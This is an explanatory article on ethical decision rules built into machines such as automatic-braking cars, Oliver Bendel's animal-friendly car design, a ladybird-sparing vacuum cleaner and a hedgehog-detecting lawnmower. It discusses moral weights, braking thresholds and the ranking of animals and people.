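# Machines that decide whom to harm: built-in ethical rules for animals and people

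## What an ethical decision module is

An ethical decision module is the part of a machine's software that uses a stated rule or formula about harm to choose an action, such as braking, halting a turbine, steering around a hedgehog, or firing a weapon. Engineers have built or proposed such rules for cars, vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers, wind turbines, a device that poisons cats, and military robots. The rules determine what the machine does when a person or an animal is in the way. They usually treat people and animals differently, and many also treat one animal differently from another. Software that can give an eagle more weight than a pigeon might, with other categories, give one person more weight than another.

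### From sensor to brake

An elk walks out in front of a Volvo that has City Safety, the company's automatic braking system. Radar registers an object ahead. A camera supplies an image, and software called a classifier labels it as a vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian or large animal. In *Man or Moose?*, Matt Schmitz's article for Cars.com, Volvo spokesman Jim Nichols says the company's classifier relies on a database of thousands of images. A decision rule then picks an action based on the label and the risk of a collision. According to Volvo's *Parameters and subfunctions for City Safety*, the car first warns the driver, then adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently, and finally brakes by itself. The driver can cancel this automatic braking by pressing hard on the accelerator.

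The rule can protect only what the classifier detects. According to Volvo's *Detection of obstacles with City Safety*, the software can detect an elk only from the side, with a clear outline, while the animal stands still or walks slowly. It misses elk that face the car or run, dogs and cats in any position, and pedestrians shorter than 80 centimetres.

Volvo's City Safety system can cut the car's speed by up to 45 km/h for a pedestrian and by up to 15 km/h for a large animal. *Limitations of City Safety* adds that braking for pedestrians switches off above 80 km/h, while braking for large animals has little effect below about 70 km/h. At 90 km/h the car may therefore brake for an elk but not for a person, so the speed reductions should not be read as a measure of how Volvo values each. The company's stated aim in braking for animals is to soften the impact at high speed. Slowing from 90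 to 75 km/h removes about 30% of the car's kinetic energy, which helps protect the people inside. Schmitz reports that crashes with deer killed nearly 200 people in the United States in 2013.

City Safety has a sensor, a classifier, a rule and an action, but no stated rule about whose harm counts for how much. An ethical decision module would add one at the third step, the rule. A human driver can choose in the moment how to crash, but an automated vehicle follows logic that somebody coded months or years earlier, as Goodall points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020). Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) looks beyond crashes and treats every decision to accept a risk, or to divide it between the car and others, as an ethical one, even in simple manoeuvres.

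### Implicit and explicit ethics

The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that most writers still use for such machines. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, separated implicit ethical agents from explicit ones. An implicit agent has its ethics in its design limits. A cash machine pays out the right amount because its makers built it that way, and it contains no representation of honesty. An explicit agent represents ethical rules and applies them to the situation it meets. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, describes such agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", and offers Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as examples, since they consult their laws before they act. (Moor's scheme has two further categories. One takes in anything whose actions have ethical effects, even a watch that gets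 its owner to appointments on time. The other is for beings with consciousness and free will, such as adult humans.)

City Safety counts as implicit under this scheme. Many of the machines with rules about animals and people are harder to classify, and Moor conceded that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree".

Philosophers disagree about which machines count as explicit ethical agents. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that cannot avoid a crash, so it counts the people in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its designers hold that maximising total happiness is right. They class the car as an explicit ethical agent, though a crude one that handles only one kind of problem and is simple enough to build now. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would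 not class it as explicit, because they think a machine that receives a table of numbers and picks the action with the best total is no more an ethical reasoner than a calculator is.

Under the paper's own test, a machine is explicit if it meets two conditions. An outside observer must have a theory of which actions count as ethical that predicts the machine's behaviour better than any rival theory, and it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions. A robot floor cleaner near a staircase is implicit if its maker can prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. It may be explicit if the maker can show only that it weighs consequences and generally avoids such things. Oddly, this means a machine loses its explicit status if it becomes perfectly reliable. The paper's reason for the distinction is practical. Harm done by an implicit machine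 is a product defect covered by ordinary liability law, whereas a court would have to ask whether an explicit machine had decided badly.

The dispute matters less than it might seem for the question of who gets how much weight. A weight in a table affects a pedestrian in the same way whether or not the machine reasons about it, and an outsider who obtains the table can read the weight. The useful question about any machine is whether somebody stated a rule about harm. Lawyers also use the older labels. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses Moor's categories in light of the European Union's AI Act.

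### Moral weight

A being's moral weight is how much harm to it counts in a decision, compared with harm to another being. If a rule treats one dog's death as equal to the deaths of ten hedgehogs, it gives a dog ten times the weight of a hedgehog. Where people are involved, a rule can do any of three things, which arguments about self-driving cars often confuse.

An ethical decision module can rank people above animals. A car might brake hard for any person, but brake for a deer only when no vehicle follows closely behind. The decision tree in Bendel's *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* follows this principle without assigning values to individual people, so the classifier needs only the category "person".

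An ethical decision module can choose whom to harm by counting people. If three pedestrians stand in the left lane and one in the right, the car goes right. The software gives each person the same weight, so it needs to know only how many people are in each lane. But counting is not morally neutral. Some philosophers refuse to weigh lives against one another at all, and the pedestrian on the right has an obvious objection to being hit to spare the other three.

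The module can also rank people, giving them different weight because of who they are. For example, if one person stands in each lane, the car steers towards the older one. German law forbids this in self-driving cars. Ranking requires finer categories than counting does, such as age, sex or status. A classifier whose only label for people is "person" cannot supply them, but engineers can train one that does. A rule that spares rare birds already depends on sorting animals into kinds, and the same arithmetic would work on kinds of people.

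### How a braking threshold contains a moral weight

A classifier can err by reporting something that is not there (a false alarm) or by failing to report something that is (a miss). The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate* describes an observer who answers "present" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. With the same evidence, a lower criterion gives fewer misses and more false alarms.

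Suppose a car's classifier puts the probability that a shape on the road is a person at 10%. The designers have set the cost of a needless hard stop at 1 and the cost of hitting a person at 50. (These numbers are invented, and 50 is absurdly low.) If the car brakes, there is a 90% chance that the stop was needless, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it drives on, the expected cost is 0.1 × 50 = 5. It should brake. At a probability of 1%, braking costs 0.99 and driving on costs 0.5, so it should drive on. The two costs are equal when the probability is

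needless stop ÷ (needless stop + miss) = 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%.

That is the threshold for braking when correct decisions are assigned zero cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general formula.

Someone who knows the threshold can also use the formula to work out how the machine weighs one error against the other, even without knowing what the designers intended.

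| The car brakes when the probability of a person reaches | Cost of a miss, counted in needless stops |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 1% | 99 |

An engineer who sets the threshold at 10% may never have thought about the value of a life. Perhaps test passengers complained about sudden stops until the engineer raised the threshold to 10%. The car still behaves exactly as if a miss were nine times as bad as a needless stop. If the same car brakes for a dog only at 50%, and a needless stop is equally bad in both cases, the car behaves as if missing a person were nine times as bad as missing a dog, a ratio hardly anyone would endorse if they saw it written down.

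The braking threshold shows how much weight the machine gives to a harm only if the probabilities are accurate and braking would prevent the harm. The inference must also account for the setting, because a needless stop is more dangerous on a motorway with a lorry behind than in a car park. This weight is the one the machine acts on, and it is not evidence of what its makers believe. The makers still have to balance preventing harm against braking needlessly. According to the owner's manual section *Driver Support*, Volvo designed City Safety to intervene as late as possible to help avoid unnecessary activation.

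Keeping the default threshold is still a choice about how bad each error is. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy and so use a threshold of 50% when there are two categories. This is the top row of the table, where overlooking a person is no worse than stopping for a shadow. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about software that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, building, person and so on. By default, the software picks the most probable label, which treats every mistake as equally bad, whether it takes a person for road or a building for a tree.

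The team, from the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, then measured how much the choice matters. They took one trained network, left it as it was, and changed only the costs of its errors. An "altruistic" setting put the safety of everyone on the road first, and people on foot above all. An "egoistic" one considered only the passenger's safety and comfort. These are the results for the area directly in front of the car:

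| Cost setting | Share of person pixels that the network found | Share of pixels labelled "person" that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Default (all errors equal) | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

On the pavement the egoistic setting did even worse, finding only 54.81% of the person pixels. Missed pixels don't necessarily mean a dead pedestrian, since the network mostly overlooked small visible parts of people who stood behind cars or around corners. Chan and colleagues also chose their cost figures ad hoc, to mark out extremes. But the share of person pixels missed rose from about 0.2% in the top row to about 30% in the bottom row, even though all three rows used the same camera images and the same network. The part of a car that engineers would normally think of as making decisions was also unchanged.

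### Strict priority and weighted sums

Once a designer writes the weights down, there are two common ways to combine them. With a weighted sum, the machine multiplies each possible harm by its probability and its weight, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the lowest total. With strict priority, the machine ranks the harms, and no amount of a lower-ranked harm outweighs a higher-ranked one. Asimov's laws use strict priority, since a robot must obey orders except where an order conflicts with the law against harming humans.

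Suppose a car will certainly kill a dog in the road unless it brakes hard, and hard braking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the driver behind. If a person counts as much as 1,000 dogs, the weighted sum gives an expected harm of 1 for driving on and 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 for braking, so the car brakes. If the risk to the driver behind rises to 1 in 500, the expected harm of braking is 2 and the car drives on. Under strict priority for people, the car drives on in both cases, even if there are a hundred dogs in the road.

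The objection to the weighted sum is that enough animals will always outweigh a person, as 1,001 dogs do with these weights. Goodall also worries, more broadly, that reducing death, injury and property damage to one comparable number is problematic for many reasons. But engineers do it because, without some guidance of this kind, an automated car can't compare risks. In Goodall's example, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge, and one of the car's three possible paths leads over the edge.

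Strict priority is unworkable when applied literally, even though it looks safer. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving gives the protection of individuals precedence over all other utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues suggest that a strict reading of this sentence would never allow the software to mistake a human for anything else. In the threshold formula, that makes the penalty for a miss infinite and the threshold zero. A network of this type gives every label at least a tiny probability at every pixel, so the car would detect possible people everywhere and never drive.

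The same problem arises with the dog. Two manoeuvres almost never carry exactly the same risk to people, so a rule that counts animals only when the human risks are tied will in practice ignore animals. A designer can fix this by treating any risk to a person below, say, one in a million as zero. The car will then brake for the dog when the road behind is nearly clear. This is still not a weighted sum, because a thousand dogs justify no more risk to people than one dog does. But the cut-off trades human risk against animal lives every time the car brakes. Over ten million such stops, each just under the limit, the rule permits about ten human deaths.

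## A car designed to brake for animals

A designer can rank harms without writing down weights by asking yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, used this method to design a car that brakes for people and some animals. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals* (2014), Bendel cites an estimate that traffic in the United States kills a million animals a day, and argues that systems that already help drivers brake could spare some of them. In 2016 he drew the rules as an annotated decision tree, a chart of questions leading to actions, with his reasons written beside the questions.

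### The questions in order

The tree deals with driving, and Bendel narrows it further to braking. The car checks its lane for objects less than 40 metres ahead. If it finds one, the software must identify it as a human being, an animal or a thing.

If it is a human being, the car makes an emergency stop, whoever the person is.

The car's response to an animal depends on the species. It should avoid hitting larger animals and give special consideration to rare ones, but it ignores insects and molluscs. Bendel also suggests that such a car could adjust its braking to an animal's age and health.

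If the obstacle is a thing, its size determines whether the car brakes. The car brakes for a large object because hitting it would damage the car and endanger the passengers. A nail can also do considerable damage, but Bendel leaves nails out to keep the decision tree manageable.

Size is an odd criterion for a design meant to help animals. In 2014 Bendel had written that size matters less to animal ethics than an animal's capacity to suffer, its age and health, how common its species is, and whether that species faces extinction. But a camera can estimate size, while no sensor measures the capacity to suffer. Size also predicts how badly a collision will damage the car.

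Rarity is a different difficulty because, as Bendel concedes, a species as such has no rights. He defends protecting species by arguing that most animals depend on others of their kind, so they usually benefit from a large enough herd or population. By this argument, killing one of the last fifty lynx in a region is worse than killing a pigeon because the other 49 lynx lose more than the other pigeons do.

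Some people who give weight to rarity also consider it when comparing animals with humans. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, interviewed eight experts, including ecologists and researchers on automated vehicles. One pointed out that there are billions of people and only a few hundred of some animals, and asked whose life is more important. Another said that only individuals are sentient, not species. Bendel's car never compares a person with a rare animal, because it stops for the person before it considers rarity. This depends on the order of the questions, because the principle that rare beings deserve extra protection doesn't itself rule out the comparison.

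### Building a tree

Bendel's method starts by limiting the machine's task. A self-driving car in ordinary traffic meets too many morally charged situations for a few rules to cover, but a few rules may be enough for one function of that car. He calls a machine with such a limited task a simple moral machine. The designer then decides whether the goal is only to save lives or also to prevent injuries, and whether it concerns people or animals, and lists the actions available at the ends of the decision tree's branches. For a drone that photographs wildlife, the actions might be taking no picture, taking one from a great height, and taking pictures from various heights.

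The designer writes the first question only after that, then adds others, up to about 10 or 20 in all. The machine must be able to answer each one with the equipment it has, so the designer can include "Is there an animal in the lane?" but probably not "Is the animal frightened?" Finally, the designer checks the tree for loops, dead ends and errors.

The designer notes the reasons for each question beside it, separating moral reasons from those of economic efficiency and operational safety. Bendel makes the moral perspective compulsory, numbers the notes within each category, and allows several notes on one question. The designer can also start with a moral assumption and derive a question from it. For the drone, the assumption that drones should not injure birds in flight leads the designer to add the question "Is it a bird?"

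Braking for a deer has a moral reason (the deer can suffer), a safety reason (the impact can injure the people in the car) and an economic one (repairs are expensive). A carmaker with no interest in animals would still have the safety and economic reasons to brake for deer. Hitting a hedgehog does little harm to a car, so only the moral reason supports braking for it, and such a carmaker would have no reason to include hedgehogs in the design.

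The notes do not affect the driving, because the car follows only the questions on the chart, not the reasons. In *LADYBIRD*, a paper on a vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds, Bendel (2017) suggests that the notes help programmers justify their choices and could also go into the instruction manual, where a car buyer could read, for example, why the car will run over a snail. The notes do not settle conflicts between reasons. Bendel mentions that designers could rank moral reasons above economic ones, or the reverse, but he does not develop the idea.

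### The 40-metre check

Bendel says that a formula should replace the figure of 40 metres, because the distance may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones. Physics supplies the formula. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of v × t during the delay t before it starts to brake, and then v² ÷ 2a while it slows at a constant rate a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

If a car starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). It travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 12.1 metres while braking.

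| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m |
| 78 km/h | 40 m |
| 100 km/h | 62 m |
| 130 km/h | 100 m |

So the car can stop within 40 metres only at speeds up to about 78 km/h. If a wet road cuts its deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, the limit falls to about 64 km/h.

The same check applies to braking for people. A car travelling at 100 km/h that first reacts to a pedestrian 40 metres away covers 14 metres before it starts to brake, slows over the remaining 26, and hits the pedestrian at about 68 km/h. The error is less serious at low speeds. A car at 30 km/h takes almost five seconds to cover 40 metres, by which time a cat would have crossed, so an emergency stop at that distance would usually be needless.

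Bendel wants emergency braking to take tailgating cars into account. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but starts 1.5 seconds later, avoiding a collision requires a gap of at least the distance covered in that time, which is 21 metres at 50 km/h and 42 metres at 100 km/h. A car with a rear-facing sensor could check the gap before braking for an animal, but the gap would often be too short on a busy motorway.

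### Small animals

Bendel gives two different reasons for leaving out insects and molluscs. In 2014 the reason was that the car could not recognise creatures as small as insects and snails. The 2016 tree leaves them out because braking for them would be uneconomical and would severely limit mobility, which is the purpose of driving. Bendel writes that if the tree included insects, the car would brake constantly or even come to a standstill in the warmer months.

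Better cameras would remove the first reason for the exemption but not the second. Neither reason implies that an insect's death is unimportant, yet the exemption gives insects a weight of zero. Bendel says openly that he set this priority in advance, but it also follows partly from the list of actions. If the car can only brake for an insect or ignore it, it has to ignore insects to get anywhere. A car that could also drive more slowly on a warm evening would have a middle option, and its designer would have to decide how much delay the insects are worth.

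Bendel wants cars to spare toads and hedgehogs. Digital Trends' *Swiss researcher offers blueprints for animal-friendly autonomous machines* quotes him as saying that such cars "would be important to me". His wider design study, Robocar, uses cameras to detect both animals and road signs. According to *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a release from the publisher De Gruyter, the car would recognise signs that warn of migrating toads, hedgehogs or deer, and would slow down or prepare to brake. Signs can help where the classifier is weak, because a camera that cannot detect a toad on wet asphalt at night may still be able to read a sign. Bendel's 2014 paper adds that signs could carry transmitters to signal to the car whether the danger is present at that moment.

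Bendel (2022), in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation*, proposes that instead of stopping for a small animal, the car could pass over it with a wheel on either side, perhaps after a slight swerve. He notes that a Mercedes S-Class can already raise its body by 8 centimetres before a side impact to protect its occupants, and that the same mechanism could give an animal more room. He adds that some countries may prohibit braking for small animals, and that the system should perhaps switch on only when there is hardly any traffic.

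That last condition keeps the risk to other drivers low, but it also removes the protection on busy roads. The car would brake for a toad on an empty lane at night, but not for one crossing during the evening rush.

### Why the design leaves people out

A car that brakes differently for a sick old fox and a healthy young one ranks individual animals. Bendel will not let it rank people. In the 2016 paper, he says that choosing between the well-being of different people will almost always be a moral dilemma, and that his car does not have to determine the value of human individuals or groups because its task is narrow.

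In *Der Roboter im Roboter*, a German essay about self-driving cars, Bendel opposes cars that decide who lives and dies by comparing people. The road is not a battlefield, he writes, and machines that let a girl live and kill a pensioner do not belong there. He also rejects drawing lots. He would build machines that make such decisions only in extreme cases, for instance if an evil power threatened us.

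In the 2017 paper, Bendel says that having a robot car judge human beings by their characteristics ("qualification") or count them ("quantification") causes practical and moral problems. He finds it much less problematic for the car to judge animals by size, appearance or species, especially when this protects certain species on rational grounds. He adds that the car can also count animals, which is sometimes useful.

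Bendel's 2016 argument for ranking animals but not people is mostly a prediction that hardly anyone will object to favouring some species if this saves lives. He may be right, but public acceptance does not show that the ranking is fair to the animals, and it would be a poor safeguard for people if opinion changed. The technical barrier to ranking people is also low. Software that can estimate the age and health of a deer could probably be trained to estimate the age of a pedestrian. In Bendel's tree, the answer "human" leads straight to an emergency stop, but a later programmer could add further questions at that point.

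Leaving the choice out of the decision tree does not prevent the situation from arising. Bendel acknowledges in the essay that even full braking often comes too late, and that a human driver may then swerve or spot a way out. He proposes keeping self-driving cars out of towns and using them mainly on motorways, where they would seldom have to choose between people. But braking for animals is most dangerous on motorways, because cars there travel well above 78 km/h and an emergency stop for a fox endangers everyone behind.

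### Bendel's own doubts

Bendel says philosophers may complain that the method ignores their theories and that engineers will fill the charts with a layman's idea of ethics. He replies that the method is workable, that it makes moral machines seem less frightening, and that designers can set out the theory in a separate document. He also warns against spending 50 years talking about machine ethics instead of producing results.

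That answers only part of the complaint, because a different ethical theory would change the decision tree's questions as well as its notes. Someone who wants to minimise total suffering would ask how many ducklings are in the road. Someone who thinks each animal has a right not to be killed might object to asking whether it belongs to a rare species. A designer who draws the tree first and adds the theory afterwards has therefore already favoured some theories over others by choosing the questions.

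Bendel also worries that measuring and working through a list of rules leaves out instinct and empathy. Many people, he says, would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. He thinks designers should not ignore such feelings, but he also sees a chance for a more rational discussion, since ugly animals, rare ones and those that an ecosystem needs deserve protection too. One expert whom Tran and colleagues interviewed admitted to valuing a dog above a spider because the dog is cuddly and the spider creepy. The annotations are useful here because a designer who wants the car to brake for kittens but not tarantulas has to write down a moral reason, and a kitten's sweetness seems a weaker reason in writing than it does while driving.

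Bendel has not yet resolved the technical doubts. Measurements may be uncertain, the weather may be bad, and people may fool the cameras on purpose. The moral module may also conflict with the software that drives the car. For example, it might signal an emergency stop for a deer while the car is halfway through overtaking a lorry, and the decision tree does not determine which module should prevail. Bendel leaves these problems to future work on better sensors and on fitting the tree into the car's overall architecture. He also mentions Bayesian networks, which work with probabilities, as a possible alternative to the tree.

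### A child taken for a dog

Uncertain measurements are most dangerous at the question "Is it a human being?", because everything the decision tree does to protect people depends on the answer. Suppose a child crouches in the road at dusk to pick up a ball, and the classifier gives a 70% probability of a dog and 30% of a child. If the software uses the more likely label, the answer is no. The car then treats the child as a common animal of medium size, and may drive on because another car is close behind.

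The designer can fix this by changing the question to "Is there at least a 2% chance that this is a human being?" That threshold is roughly right if hitting a person is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, and a more realistic ratio would lower it. The car would then stop for the child, and also for many dogs, small deer and bin bags that it could not confidently tell from a child. Even without a rule about animals, this caution about people would protect animals about the size of a child, but not smaller ones such as hedgehogs.

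Tran and colleagues collected 39 YouTube videos of animals meeting autonomous machines, 15 of them involving road vehicles. In some, the screen inside a Tesla showed a deer as a pedestrian, a small bird or a large cat. The screen may differ from what the driving software uses, so these errors do not prove that the car would have acted on the wrong label. If it did, mistaking a deer for a pedestrian would make the car brake harder than its makers intended. Mistaking a child for a deer would be more dangerous, because the car might not brake at all.

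Production cars can also fail to detect people. Volvo's City Safety does not detect pedestrians shorter than 80 centimetres, and a crouching child can easily be shorter than that. According to Volvo's *Detection of obstacles with assistance at risk of collision*, it also does not detect pedestrians who contrast poorly with the background or carry larger objects.

### Cars that already brake for large animals

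Volvo's braking for large animals mainly protects the people in the car. According to the XC40 owner's manual, its main purpose is to soften the impact at higher speeds. The system can reduce the car's speed by at most 15 km/h, which takes about half a second at the braking rate assumed above. Even with the full reduction, a car travelling at 100 km/h still hits the elk at 85 km/h, and the elk will almost certainly die.

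A system designed to save the animal would be useful mainly at lower speeds, where slowing the car a little more might let the animal survive the collision. Volvo's system is less effective at those speeds.

In the 2022 review, Bendel names two cars already on sale that brake for large animals, the Mercedes S-Class and the Tesla Model S. He writes that they do so to keep their passengers unhurt and the bodywork intact, and that they simply run over small animals. The size threshold may also reflect what cameras can detect, since a cat is harder to spot than a horse. But it falls roughly where an animal becomes dangerous to the occupants, and it does not depend on the capacity to suffer, since a dog can suffer as much as a deer. In an annotated decision tree for these cars, the question about large animals would need only a safety note and an economic note. An elk still benefits if the warning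 comes early enough for the driver to stop.

Even a carmaker that cares only about its passengers has to tell some animals apart, as Volvo found in Australia. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), kangaroos are involved in 20,000 accidents a year there, and in 2015 Volvo sent a team to the Australian Capital Territory to film their roadside behaviour. Volvo's software, designed with animals such as moose in mind, struggled to detect kangaroos. Just Auto reports that Volvo was testing self-driving XC90 prototypes in the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, and that the software used the road surface as a reference point.

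Geometry explains why hopping confuses a system of this kind. A camera can estimate how far away an animal is from the place where its feet meet the road in the image. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and a kangaroo is 30 metres away, with its feet half a metre in the air. The line from the camera past the kangaroo's feet reaches the road 45 metres ahead, so the software places the animal there:

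30 × 1.5 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5) = 45 metres

When the kangaroo lands, its apparent distance drops back to 30 metres. Bendel's tree has a fixed check at 40 metres, so the animal would seem to leave the danger zone with every hop. Gizmodo Australia reports that David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, described the same effect, in which a kangaroo looks further away in mid-flight and closer when it lands. Its outline also changes between sitting, standing and moving.

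Volvo expected to find a technical solution. The Australian edition of its *Detection of obstacles with assistance at risk of collision* now says that the function can detect large animals crossing in front of the car. However, Volvo's *Detecting obstacles with assistance during collision risks* gives moose and horses as its examples, and the company's warning about running animals seems to cover a kangaroo hopping quickly across a road.

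An expert interviewed by Tran and colleagues said that kangaroos move in unpredictable bursts, whereas cassowaries, which are large flightless birds, tend to follow set paths. A car that could tell the two apart would predict their movements better. Its software would then include the label "kangaroo" to protect passengers, and a designer could later use the same categories to give kangaroos more or less weight than cassowaries in the car's decisions.

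Cars can also fail to detect animals that stand still. Two of the videos that Tran and colleagues collected show Teslas in Full Self-Driving mode hitting motionless deer at night, although successful detections were more common than failures. One of their experts imagined a button that turns animal avoidance on or off. A driver who turned it off might arrive sooner but harm more animals.

Bendel presented Robocar to Daimler and Audi. He had the impression that they regarded the deaths of small animals as collateral damage, and neither company afterwards announced any work on the problem. In 2022 he still described the car as purely conceptual. He and his students did build much smaller animal-friendly machines, including a robot vacuum cleaner and a lawnmower.

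## A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds and a mower that stops for hedgehogs

Bendel's students at the FHNW School of Business built the vacuum cleaner in 2017 and the lawnmower in 2019 and 2020. Both machines move slowly and nobody drives close behind them, so they can stop without endangering anyone. This let their designers protect animals, including insects, that Bendel's car would run over.

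### LADYBIRD

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles and spiders along with the crumbs. Bendel sketched an alternative called LADYBIRD in 2014 and drew its annotated decision tree a year later. While vacuuming, the robot checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big it is. The robot stops at once if the animal would fit into the nozzle, as a ladybird would, but carries on if it is too large, like a cat.

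The accounts differ on how long the robot waits. *Toward animal-friendly robots* says it stops until the insect has moved on, while Bendel (2019), in *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt*, says it stops "for a while". A robot that waits for the insect to leave will stay stopped in front of a dead ladybird or a red button it mistakes for one, but a robot that restarts after, say, two minutes will suck up a ladybird that is resting. According to the 2017 paper, the robot could alert the owner, who can carry the animal outside, or try to scare the animal away.

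Bendel planned to combine three methods to recognise ladybirds. Colour sensors would detect red or yellow, pattern recognition would measure the size and spacing of the spots, and image recognition would identify the whole animal. He wanted all three because other things, such as a piece of pizza, can also be red with spots.

The three students who built the prototype fitted only the colour sensor. They studied business information systems, assembled the robot from ready-made modules and wrote its rules in Java. Bendel explains in the 2022 review that they lacked the time and experience for the rest, and he calls the result primitive. The robot recognises an abstracted ladybird, stops in front of it and sounds an alarm, for which the team chose a woman's cry.

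A colour sensor cannot determine whether an object is alive or how big it is, so the prototype relies on the colour red instead. It would presumably also stop for other red objects, such as pizza. Bendel's 2022 review reports no trial with live ladybirds and no error rate. He presents the robot as a demonstration that a machine can follow a simple moral rule, and says that ladybirds on household floors are not a pressing problem.

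### Welfare, usefulness or charm

Bendel chose the ladybird three years before the students started. In his 2017 paper, he wrote that many people like ladybirds and that people in some countries regard them as lucky charms. Ladybirds also eat aphids, and because they crawl slowly and seldom fly off, they cannot easily escape.

Usefulness and welfare are reasons to spare spiders as well as ladybirds. Spiders also eat pests, and if insects and spiders can suffer at all, being vacuumed up is presumably as bad for one as for the other. Yet Bendel notes that some people use a vacuum cleaner specifically to remove spiders, woodlice or flies, and suggests that LADYBIRD could make an exception and not spare these animals. He admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach. A robot that spared ladybirds but not spiders would reflect which animals people like.

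Usefulness is a weak reason to spare ladybirds indoors. A living room has no aphids except on the odd houseplant, so a ladybird becomes useful again only if somebody carries it outside. Bendel also accepts that people may have to act against beneficial insects when there is a plague of them. At one event, an audience member described ladybirds as little monsters that overrun the world and destroy it. In a note to the 2019 chapter, Bendel concedes that some species threaten plants and animals, but says that most are useful or harmless and that the project is about the principle. The prototype's colour sensor could not distinguish the harmful species from the others.

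In 2021 Bendel called for a right to life and to physical integrity for all primates, other mammals, reptiles and amphibians, according to Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026), a web page that follows his work. The list does not include insects, so his views on animal rights do not obviously cover the ladybird. They are still compatible with LADYBIRD if an insect has even a small moral weight, because stopping for one in a living room takes only a few seconds.

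The students chose the ladybird mainly for its charm; a small weight for insects in general does not explain that choice. Technology also played a part, because a simple sensor can detect the red wing cases that people find pretty. Detecting a brown woodlouse on a brown carpet would have required image recognition, which the students had no time to build.

Bendel would let the owner decide which animals to spare, and suggests a "kill button" for particular species or a menu for adjusting the vacuum cleaner's morality. In the 2017 paper he argues that household machines do not need an ethics that everyone shares, because the robot only does what its owner would do, and that the market for them works like the market for fair trade products. This explains how such a robot could find buyers, but it does not justify letting a spider's life depend on who owns the house.

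### HAPPY HEDGEHOG

The danger to hedgehogs is more serious. Bendel estimates that robotic mowers probably kill thousands of them a year worldwide, mostly young ones, though cars kill many more. Robophilosophy's *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* quotes a 2021 study in which Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues ran 18 robotic mowers into dead hedgehogs. No mower detected a carcass without touching it, and none detected the young hedgehogs at all. Some models caused extensive damage, while others consistently caused none. Rasmussen and colleagues add that European hedgehogs are in decline and that many of them will probably meet several robotic mowers in their lifetimes.

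Between June 2019 and January 2020, four of Bendel's students (Emanuel Graf, Kevin Bollier, Michel Beugger and Vay Lien Chang) built a mower that is meant to detect a hedgehog before reaching it. A thermal camera scans for anything warm in the mower's path. When it detects something, the mower pauses and points a camera at the object, with a lamp on top to light the scene at night. Image recognition software trained on more than 300 photographs of hedgehogs then checks the image. If the software identifies a hedgehog, the mower stops for an extended period.

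Either check would be a nuisance on its own. A thermal camera cannot tell a hedgehog from a cat or a stone that has been in the sun, and image recognition without it would have to search every patch of grass. The drawback of combining them is that a hedgehog has to pass both checks. Suppose the thermal camera finds 95% of hedgehogs and the software recognises 90% of those. (These figures are invented.) The mower then makes its long stop for

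0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of hedgehogs.

In return, the mower makes far fewer needless long stops. If it meets 40 other warm objects in a night and the software mistakes one in 20 for a hedgehog, it makes two such stops instead of 40.

The real figures may be better or worse. Bendel says the mower detected hedgehogs "with ease" in the laboratory, and Robophilosophy says "quite accurately", but neither gives an error rate. In a garden, Bendel expects the mower to have trouble with hedgehogs that face away from it, tall dense grass and dirty lenses. However good it is, the mower would also fail the test that Rasmussen and colleagues used, because a carcass that has cooled to the temperature of the lawn does not show up on a thermal camera, so a fair test would need warm carcasses.

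Thermal cameras already protect fawns from mowers. Rehkitzrettung Schweiz flies drones with thermal cameras over Swiss meadows before farmers cut them, and has saved many thousands of fawns, according to Robophilosophy's *ACI 2026 Proceedings*. Fawns often keep still when danger approaches, so they are easy for a mower to hit but also easy to find. A person, rather than image-recognition software, spots the fawn in the images, and a driver or helper carries it out of the field.

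HAPPY HEDGEHOG had no annotated decision tree. Bendel (2018) had written in *Towards animal-friendly machines* that such trees guarantee "well-founded, secure actions", though not without problems and contradictions. The two prototypes suggest that the sensors matter more than the tree, since LADYBIRD had a tree but could not have distinguished a ladybird from a red toy brick.

### One species or all small animals

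Bendel says the mower could also learn to recognise foxes, birds and insects. This should work for foxes and birds, since they are warm. But an insect is usually about as warm as the grass around it, so the thermal camera would not register it, and the mower would not check the image or apply any rule. The same is often true of frogs and snakes, which Bendel thinks should have a right to life.

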